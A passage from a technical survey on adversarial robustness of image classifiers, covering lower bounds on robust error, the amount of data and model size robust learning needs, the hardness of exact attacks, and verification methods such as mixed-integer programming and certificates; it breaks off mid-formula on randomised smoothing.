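| MNIST, ℓ2 length 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.7% | 53.0% | 29.2% |

By these estimates, concentration could explain at most about 78% of the model's robust error in the first row, 11% in the second and 55% in the third. The real gaps may be wider, because a better search could find a region with a lower robust error, and a stronger attack could raise the model's robust error. But the method doesn't use the labels, so it leaves out any limit that comes from similar images in different classes. It might also be impossible to train a classifier that errs exactly on the region found.

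Later networks showed that robust error on CIFAR-10 could be reduced. One of those in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) has a robust error of about 29% under AutoAttack. Further progress may be possible, because Mahloujifar and colleagues had found a region with a robust error of 18% for an ordinary error rate of about 6%.

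### The number of pixels

Shafahi and colleagues found that higher dimension alone does not make images harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at ℓ2 length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable at length bε, and the converse also holds. The enlargement also multiplies each image's ℓ2 length by b, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both have about 3,100 values per image. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

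Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared several resolutions of the same images, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures made by ten AI image generators. To see how tightly each class is packed, they drew the smallest box around its images along the directions in which they vary most. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.45. At 96 by 96 pixels, the sides had shrunk to about 0.05. (Each class needed at least 30,000 images for this, so they added flipped, cropped and filtered copies.)

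Such tight packing makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless here. For the seeds at the lowest resolution, the bound would begin to apply only to changes that move a typical pixel by half its full range. Robustness also requires tight packing. Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension. The classes must also be far enough apart, which is hard to check for real photographs.

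Even so, larger images were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, using four architectures and either ordinary training or one of three defences. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the AI-generated images from the smallest size to the largest.

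They leave open whether the extra vulnerability at high resolution comes from geometry, the data or the networks. A simple argument suggests that it comes from the networks and is probably not a limit that the data impose. A classifier for large photographs could average blocks of pixels and pass the smaller image to the network trained at that size. This combined classifier would be about as accurate as the small network. It would also be at least as hard to fool, measured by mean squared change, because averaging never increases that change. The match is only approximate, because the researchers resized their images by interpolation.

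### How many dimensions a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation based on dimension. For a given network and class, they consider all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure the samples' dimension by the participation ratio,

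(Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in one class, it was about 10, and a second method gave about 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction must pass close to every image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072.

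Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional classes, as predicted. Classes in the most robust networks still had roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, depending on the method. In the classes with the lowest dimension, some samples from these networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

The correlation is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because the sampling method partly produces it. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is fragile, the search stops close to its starting point, and the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. A high ratio may therefore be a result of fragility rather than its cause. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the measured dimension was about the same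 for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The comparison with people is also uneven, because the photographs of cats in a dataset, for example, are only a small part of what a person would confidently recognise as a cat.

### Pairs of examples that an attacker can merge

Labelled examples can give a limit without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose two examples have different labels, and an attacker can move both to the same point. A classifier assigns that point only one label, so under attack it misclassifies at least one of the two. For an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget β, such a point exists whenever the examples are at most 2β apart.

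In the three-point example, (0, 0) and (0, 3) have different labels and are 3 apart, so with a budget of 1.5 every classifier fails on at least one of the three training points. With a budget of 1.3, this limit does not apply, and nearest neighbour classifies all three points correctly under every permitted change. The widest-margin line fails on all three because it is 1.2 away from each, which is less than the budget.

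With more examples, the limit depends on how many separate pairs they can form, each with a minus and a plus example no more than twice the budget apart. Suppose the minus examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the plus examples are at 2.8, 3.5, 5 and 6, and the budget is 0.5. If 2 is paired with 2.8 and 3 with 3.5, every classifier fails on at least one example in each pair, so at least two of the eight examples fail, a robust error of 25%. Pairing 3 with 2.8 would leave no second pair. A cutoff at 2.75 reaches this limit because it fails only on the examples at 2.8 and 3.

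Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two equally common classes, the best pairing always gives the exact limit, which some classifier reaches. Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving probability between two examples is 0 if an attacker can merge them and 1 if not. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same theory to derive general formulas for the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack.

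Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for pairs of classes, using 2,000 training images from each class. For the digits 3 and 7, they measured the distance between every 3 and every 7, marked the pairs at most 2β apart, and found the largest set of those pairs that used no image twice. They did the same for two classes of clothing and two CIFAR-10 classes.

In each case, the robust error of adversarially trained networks was above the limit, and the gap grew with the budget. On the CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training stopped working at an ℓ2 budget of about 1.5, although the limit didn't reach the error rate of guessing until a much larger budget. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so far apart that the limits were of little interest.

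These numbers are exact for the 4,000 images, and the training data and the perturbation set fully determine them. On average, they overstate how well a classifier can do on the distribution the images came from, because a classifier can fit a finite sample better than it can fit new images.

### From a limit to a perturbation

No bound of this kind gives the worst change to one input of one model. Concentration arguments give a share of inputs or an average distance, but not the direction of the perturbation. Pairing comes closer because it supplies an attack, moving both examples to a point they can share, but it doesn't determine which of the two a given model will get wrong. An example with no partner within 2β can also have a successful perturbation in a particular model, as the widest-margin line shows at a budget of 1.3.

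Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two Gaussian classes, which makes it possible to compare such an attack with the true worst case. As in the earlier example, each input has a coarse number, which averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, and a faint number, which averages 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker can again move each number by up to 0.2.

The limit comes from an attack that adds (−0.2, −0.1) to every plus input and (0.2, 0.1) to every minus input. Afterwards, the faint number averages 0 in both classes and carries no information about the class, while the coarse number averages 0.8 for plus inputs and −0.8 for minus inputs. Every classifier then misclassifies at least 21% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the sign of the coarse number has a robust error of exactly 21%, so no other attack can raise its error further.

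The distribution and the perturbation set alone determine this attack, so no model is needed to compute it. The classifier that is most accurate on ordinary inputs has weights of 1 and 40, and this attack makes it misclassify 36% of inputs. The worst-case perturbation for that classifier shifts plus inputs by (−0.2, −0.2) and minus inputs by (0.2, 0.2), and makes it misclassify 92%.

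## How much data a robust classifier needs

A learner needs a classifier that stays correct under every permitted perturbation, so it doesn't have to know in advance which one an attacker will use. Finding such a classifier may take more training examples than ordinary learning does. The number of extra examples depends on whether the inputs come from one particular distribution or from the worst possible one.

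### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from a network whose robustness on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to new images. They adversarially trained a large network until it withstood attacks on essentially all the training images. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under one, though later networks have done much better. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images.

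To see whether a shortage of data could explain such a gap, they analysed a two-class problem in which each input is a list of D numbers. The plus class has a centre that the learner doesn't know, and the minus class has the opposite centre. Each input equals its class's centre plus independent normal noise. The entries of the centre are typically about 1 in size.

A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose D is 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. Trained on one example, this classifier gets about 0.3% of new inputs wrong. A typical input's score is about 10,000 on the correct side of zero, but an attacker who can move each number in the input by 0.25 can shift the score by about 12,100, so the robust error is about 72%. With five examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out.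 The attacker can shift the score by only about 5,700, and the robust error falls to 0.7%.

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the fourth root of D, so that one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy. For perturbations limited to a fixed size of at most 0.25, they prove that the averaging learner needs a number of examples proportional to √D to be robust, and that any learner needs at least about √D/log D. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reports that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended this gap between ordinary and robust learning to other measures of perturbation size.

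The constants in the lower bound are small, so with 10,000 numbers per input and a perturbation budget of 0.25, it doesn't even rule out robust learning from one example. With 100 million numbers per input and a noise level of 60, the bound shows that no learner with five examples can do noticeably better than guessing, while the averaging learner needs about 170 examples to bring its robust error below 1%.

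The proof of the lower bound uses a perturbation that the attacker can compute from the training data and the noise level. The attacker computes the best estimate of the plus centre by multiplying each of the n examples by its label, adding the results, and dividing by n + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The attacker then subtracts this estimate from plus inputs and adds it to minus inputs. Given only the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. The entries of the estimate fit within the perturbation budget when the examples are few and noisy, but become too large as the sample grows.

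In this problem, a small training set therefore determines a perturbation that is damaging whatever training rule is used, though not necessarily the worst one.

For some other distributions, robustness doesn't require extra data. In a second problem, every number in the input is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each number with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after one example too. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to be robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

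Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of three image collections. The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. The difference was clearest on a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, where ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient-based attack, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

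### A class that defeats its own members

Results that hold for every distribution need a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, usually the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them plus or minus, some member of the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Cutoffs on a line, with plus to the right, have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but can't label the left of two points plus and the right one minus. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3.

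In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can return any member of the class that fits the sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method can fail when an adversary perturbs the inputs, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

A version of the construction with 300 inputs shows why. The inputs all have the label plus, and their perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier answers minus at 100 damaging points, each in a different perturbation set, and plus everywhere else. For every choice of 100 inputs, the class contains a classifier that is fragile at exactly those inputs, and no two classifiers share a damaging point. The VC dimension is 1 because two damaging points of the same classifier always get the same label,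 and damaging points of different classifiers never both get minus.

Suppose that only 200 of the inputs occur, and that the learner gets 100 examples. One member of the class is robust at all 200, but the learner can't tell which from its sample. It has seen at most 100 of the inputs, and at least half of those it hasn't seen occur. Any classifier it returns from the class must be fragile at 100 inputs. By symmetry, on average at least 50 of these are among the 200 that occur, so the average robust error is at least 25%.

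More examples would solve this particular problem. But Montasser and colleagues combine constructions of every size into one class, which still has VC dimension 1. For any number of examples, every learner that must return a member of this class fails on some distribution.

The classifier that answers plus everywhere is robust at all 300 inputs, but it isn't in the class. A learner could build it by taking a majority vote of any three different members, since at most one of them is wrong at any point. Researchers call a learner "improper" if it may return a classifier from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their bound on the number of examples grew roughly with the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger and can reach 2,047 when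 the VC dimension is 10.

A finite VC dimension isn't always necessary for robust learning. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one example is enough to choose between them when one of them is always right.

### Voting over random halves

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed the second factor. Let d be the VC dimension, ε the highest robust error the learner will accept, and δ the accepted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse result. (These ε and δ are not the budget and the perturbation.) If some member of the class has no robust error, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to

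(d + log(1/δ))/ε

for every perturbation set. This matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor. If no member is perfect, the learner can get within ε of the best member's robust error with a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which again matches ordinary learning. Nobody can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because one permitted choice is the set that contains only the unchanged input.

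Robust empirical risk minimisation returns the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri run it on random subsets of the sample, keeping each example with probability one half. The final classifier labels each input by a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The exact version uses every possible subset of the sample and gives each resulting classifier one vote.

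One run of robust training can produce a classifier that misclassifies points near examples outside its training data. A majority vote among several such classifiers fails only if at least half of them are wrong at the same point, and the proof shows that this can happen only rarely.

### Why at most 60d examples fail

Take a sample of m examples on which some member of the class is robust. Remove one example, build the voting classifier from the rest, and test it on the removed example under attack. Repeat this for every example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the total number of failures is at most 60d, however large the sample is. The argument counts subsets:

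1. Suppose q examples fail. For each one, fix a perturbed input that fools the vote.
2. At least half of the classifiers trained without a failed example are wrong at its perturbed input. Half of all subsets leave that example out, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong there.
3. On average, a subset's classifier is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q perturbed inputs. It follows that at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
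4. A classifier trained with an example is correct on all of that example's permitted perturbations. So if a classifier is wrong at r of the perturbed inputs, its subset must have left out all r of the corresponding examples. Only a share 2^(−r) of subsets do that.
5. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least d. Here e is about 2.718.

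Steps 3 to 5 together require

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q can't be too large. For d = 10 and q = 600, the left side would be about 10^36 and the right side about 10^23, so q can't be 600 when d = 10.

With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, at most 600 removed examples, or 1%, fail. A removed example is like a new one from the same distribution, so the expected robust error of the voting classifier is also at most 1%. To get a guarantee that holds for nearly every sample and not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a voting classifier from each of many initial segments of the sample and then combine these classifiers by a vote.

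The exact vote would take 2^60,000 training runs. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same result, and the number of runs per stretch grows with the dual VC dimension. The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel. According to the paper's disclosure, the main technical ideas came from an iterative process between the two researchers and the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

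Slightly earlier, Montasser (2026) had independently proved the same rate for the case where the class contains a perfect robust classifier, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. His learner also takes a majority vote, but it draws its subsamples with replacement. When the class contains no such classifier, his bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

Montasser also proved that for every VC dimension d, there are classes for which a learner that relies on robust training needs at least 2^(d+1) − 1 training runs (2,047 when d = 10), even with unlimited examples. With fewer runs, the learner has a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time on some distribution. For many natural classes, including linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is much smaller, so his method needs far fewer runs.

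### The worst distribution and a particular one

The new theorem is consistent with the √D gap because the two results make different comparisons. Linear classifiers like those in the Gaussian example, with 10,000 weights, have VC dimension 10,000. For an error of 1%, the general bound is proportional to 10,000/0.01, or a million examples. Some distributions require about that many, up to a constant, for ordinary learning. On the Gaussian distribution, the averaging learner needed far fewer, with one example for ordinary accuracy and five for robustness.

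Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed on a distribution where ordinary learning needs few, but the total stays within a constant multiple of what ordinary learning needs on the hardest distribution. An engineer works with one distribution, so Schmidt and colleagues' comparison is closer to what an engineer would notice.

The theorem also shows that a learner can resist attacks without identifying the worst-case perturbation against its final classifier. The proof uses perturbed inputs only to count failures, and the learner never computes them. The learner does need the perturbation set, which the training data don't supply, and a solver that carries out robust training exactly, which is hard for large networks.

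Adversarial training only approximates such a solver, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that it can also overfit, since longer training sometimes lowers the robust loss on training images while reducing robustness on new ones. They suggest that voting over adversarially trained networks might help but ran no experiments.

Another obstacle is that a large network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of weights, up to a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1 million, the 60d lemma requires 6 billion examples to guarantee a robust error of 1%. The corresponding bounds for ordinary learning are just as pessimistic for networks that learn well in practice, so the theorem gives little indication of how many images such a network needs.

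### The size of the model

Even with enough data, a model may be too small to fit them smoothly. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, measured here in ℓ2 length. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p weights fits n noisy examples with D numbers each, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

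√(nD/p)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level. "Fits" means that the model's average squared error on the training labels is below the noise level in those labels, so it must have memorised some of the noise. Memorising n labels takes roughly n weights, or about nD if the function must be nowhere steep.

The proof starts with a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and inputs scaled to a length of about 1. If the inputs are concentrated in the same sense as in the limits on every classifier, the function's output is nearly the same for most of them, so the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nD/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nD/L², which rearranges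 to the law.

The law is close to the best possible, because a function with one smooth bump around each training input fits all the labels with a small Lipschitz constant and has n(D + 1) parameters.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nD is about 47 million. The lower bound on the steepness is ten times as high with 470,000 weights as with 47 million. But the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the requirement to 1 to 10 million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million.

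For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion weights, whereas the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because the law concerns ℓ2 changes to the input and the experiments used ℓ∞ ones.

The law also doesn't show that a classifier is vulnerable at typical inputs. A small Lipschitz constant L guarantees robustness, because a perturbation must have size at least 1/L to bring a score of 1 down to zero. But a large L only means that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. The steep places are then rare, and an attacker may not be able to reach them from most inputs.

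The label noise is essential too, because without it a small model might be able to represent a smooth function that gives the correct labels. An engineer can also avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model memorises noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one doesn't avoid it, because the law also applies to the small network.

The proof assumes that the weights aren't extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can violate the law without this assumption. They left the two-layer case open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another.

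### Resisting all but a small share of perturbations

An engineer can also settle for a weaker goal. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as a failure only if the classifier's chance of error on a random perturbation from the perturbation set exceeds a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a classifier can be wrong on up to 1% of the permitted perturbations of an input and still pass.

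Robey and colleagues report that learning of this kind can need no more examples than ordinary learning, even when worst-case learning needs arbitrarily many. The class with 300 inputs shows how this can happen. Each damaging perturbation is a single point in its perturbation set, so if the set is continuous, a random perturbation has zero probability of hitting it. Every classifier in the class is therefore robust to random perturbations, and the learner can return any of them. The contrast with worst-case learning has since narrowed, because the 2026 theorems show that a learner allowed to return a classifier outside the class needs no more than the ordinary worst-case number of examples.

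On CIFAR-10, the training method beat the alternatives tested by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99% of the permitted perturbations, and it took considerably less computation than adversarial training.

This goal suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, much better than it suits an attacker who searches for harmful changes. The linear classifier that learned from a single Gaussian example meets it easily. Random changes of up to 0.25 in each of the 10,000 numbers typically shift its score by only about 90, which is far too little to matter. An attacker held to the same limit can still make it misclassify most inputs.

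## Computing the exact worst case when the model is known

Given a model's trained weights, a computer could in principle find the worst-case perturbation of an input by trying every permitted image. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. An exact method is therefore practical only if it needs far less computation than trying them all.

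### How a network can encode a logical formula

For networks built from ReLUs, an exact method that is fast on every network almost certainly doesn't exist. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem about formulas such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

in which each variable is either true or false. The task is to decide whether any assignment makes the whole formula true. 3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that a proposed assignment is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

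A ReLU network can evaluate these formulas. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or c" has the value

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 0 only if all three variables are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. If there are m clauses, one more ReLU adds up their values and subtracts m − 1, so it outputs 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

Katz and colleagues used a construction of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved the same for adversarial attacks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). In their proof, the attacker starts from an input whose values are all 1/2 and may change each value by up to 1/2. The network first rounds every value above 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0. (Two ReLUs per value can do this because computers store inputs with finite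 precision, which leaves a small gap between 1/2 and the next value up.) It then outputs "1" if the rounded values satisfy the 3-SAT formula and "0" otherwise, except that it always outputs "0" at the starting point. A successful perturbation therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so an exact attack that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without them it reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network's output ever reaches zero is NP-complete even with four units per layer and a single number as input. For networks of that width applied repeatedly to their own output, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even estimating the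 worst-case output to within a fixed error below 1/4 is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

All of these results concern the hardest networks, which may not resemble trained ones. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode formulas without considering how likely training is to produce them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned weights, but adding noise to a hard network doesn't make it a trained one. Even networks built to be hard are manageable when they are small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four programs solved all 100 test networks that encode 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables.

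### Searching for a robust network

An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, but a defender training a network needs parameters that withstand all of them. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such parameters exist is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even when the network has to be robust on just one input. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an NP-type search can solve if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Under a standard conjecture, its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

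The proof uses the same kind of formula but divides the variables into two groups. The defender sets the first group as parameters of the network, and the attacker sets the second group through the input. Parameters are robust if no choice by the attacker makes the formula true, so the defender has to find one good setting and also rule out exponentially many replies to it. The proof allows only the values 0 and 1 for these parameters and fixes the rest of the network. Without some restriction, the defender could set all the weights to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust but useless because it would give the same answer for every input.

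Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. That is plausible but far from proved, since those attackers mostly used fast heuristics and never had to solve the NP-complete problem.

A defender can also avoid the search for robust parameters by checking each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if a change of size ε or less alters the network's answer. If an attacker changes the answer by moving x to x′ within that distance, the defence flags x′, because x is within ε of it and has a different answer. Running the check is NP-hard, but finding an unflagged adversarial input further away than ε is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so the attacker has the harder problem. However, the check also flags unperturbed inputs near a decision boundary, and for a fragile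 network nearly all inputs are near one.

Computation can also be the obstacle to learning from data, even when the data are sufficient. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, prove that robust learning often needs few examples. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner that tries them all needs a number of examples proportional to log N, but trying them all can take exponential time.

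They then construct a two-class task for which a simple linear classifier quickly reaches good accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier. At its core, the task uses inputs that are Gaussian except along a few hidden, randomly chosen directions, where the two classes are far apart. Even along those directions, each class matches a Gaussian in its mean, variance and many higher moments, so summary statistics barely reveal the directions.

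Bubeck and colleagues' hardness proof covers learners that use the data only to estimate averages, such as the share of plus inputs whose first number is above 2. Most standard methods can work this way, including stochastic gradient descent. Every such learner needs exponentially many averages to become robust on this task, even against small perturbations and even if each average is exponentially precise. The proof does not cover nearest neighbour, which uses individual examples. They expect it to need exponentially many examples here but have not proved it. It is unknown whether real photographs hide robust classifiers in a similar way.

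### One choice for each undecided ReLU

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off. Exact methods use this by searching over patterns of active units instead of over inputs. Take a network with a single input x and the score

f(x) = 1.2 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

where a positive score is correct. Let the original input be 0 and the budget 1. If the first unit is on and the second is off, the score is 1.2 − x, which falls to 0.2 at x = 1. If the second is on and the first is off, the score falls to 0.2 at x = −1. The changes 1 and −1 are therefore both worst-case perturbations, and neither causes an error.

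Mixed-integer programming turns this search into a problem for a standard solver:

1. For each ReLU, compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value s that it receives anywhere in the perturbation set.
2. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0. If l is at least 0, it always outputs s. Neither case needs a choice.
3. Every other ReLU is undecided. Give it a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require its output z to satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua and z ≤ s − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0.
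4. Minimise the correct class's score minus the score of one other class, and repeat this for each other class.

If any of these minimums is negative, the solver has found a perturbation that causes an error. If all are positive, no such perturbation exists. Solvers use the gap between scores because cross-entropy isn't linear. To find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, the solver instead minimises the size of the change while requiring the answer to be wrong.

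With 50 undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15. Branch and bound rules out many at once, so it doesn't have to check most of them individually. In the example, each unit outputs at most 1, so the score is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is too low to rule out an error, so the method considers separately the cases where the first unit is on and off. If it is on, x is at least 0 and the second unit outputs 0, so the score is at least 0.2. If it is off, only the second unit can lower the score, so the score is again at least 0.2. Therefore no perturbation within the budget causes an error.

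In a larger network, the method keeps splitting every part whose lower bound is negative. It stops when no such part is left or when it finds an input that causes an error. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex works in much the same way, by splitting a problem in two according to whether a ReLU is on or off.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. In the example, the first unit's output never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second's never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Together the two outputs subtract at most 1 from the score, which proves without any split that the score is at least 0.2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds like these for every layer on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound.

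Finding exact distances takes a lot of computation, even for small networks. Marro and Lombardi used a mixed-integer solver on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They tested roughly 2,300 MNIST digits and 2,300 CIFAR-10 photographs, with nine trained networks for each dataset. The whole experiment, including some heuristic attacks that needed much less computation, took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per image for each network. The solver failed to find the exact optimum for 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs.

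At that rate, it is feasible to test whether small networks with different seeds share a worst case, which is still an unanswered question. Testing 20 copies on 300 inputs would take 6,000 runs, or about 6,500 core-hours, if maximising the loss takes about as much computation as minimising the distance.

### Why nearest neighbour is easier

A nearest-neighbour classifier consists of its stored training points, and its smallest successful perturbation is much easier to compute. (It has no graded loss to maximise.) Suppose x is a minus input that the classifier labels correctly. An altered input x′ becomes plus when some plus point p is closer to it than every minus point q. Comparing the squared distances to p and q gives the condition

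2(q − p) · x′ ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

with equality on the boundary. The squared length of x′ has cancelled out, so the condition is linear in x′. For a fixed p, the conditions for all the minus points together describe a convex region. Finding the point of that region closest to x is a convex problem, which solvers handle in polynomial time. Solving it for each plus point and keeping the shortest distance gives the exact answer. In the three-point example, the two problems give distances of 1.0 and 1.5.

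An MNIST digit and all 60,000 training images give about 54,000 problems with about 6,000 conditions each. Any single condition gives a lower bound on the distance, so the solver can skip every p for which that bound exceeds the shortest distance found so far.

Given the nearest-neighbour rule and a measure of distance, the training points determine the smallest successful perturbation and make it practical to compute. The computation gets harder when several neighbours vote, because each possible set of neighbours has its own convex region, and a thousand points contain about 8 trillion sets of five.

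### Certificates

An engineer who needs only a guarantee can stop after the bounding step. In the example with two ReLUs, the simplest lower bound on the score was −0.8, although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound was too low because the calculation allowed both units to output 1 at once, which no input makes them do. Bounds of this kind never underestimate the damage, so a positive lower bound is a certificate, a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. If the bound is negative, the network may or may not be robust at that input.

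Unlike a certificate, an attack can only prove that the network isn't robust at an input. If it fails, the network may still not be robust there. The share of inputs with a certificate is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the share that survives attack is an upper limit. Likewise, the smallest successful perturbation is no longer than the one an attack finds, and it is longer than the length a certificate gives. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a trade-off between verifiers that always reach an answer but may need exponential time and verifiers that rely on a fast bound but sometimes reach no answer.

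Randomised smoothing provides certificates without looking inside the network. It replaces the network with a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p the share of noisy copies that the network labels "cat". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that after a change of ℓ2 length r, the share is still at least

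Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

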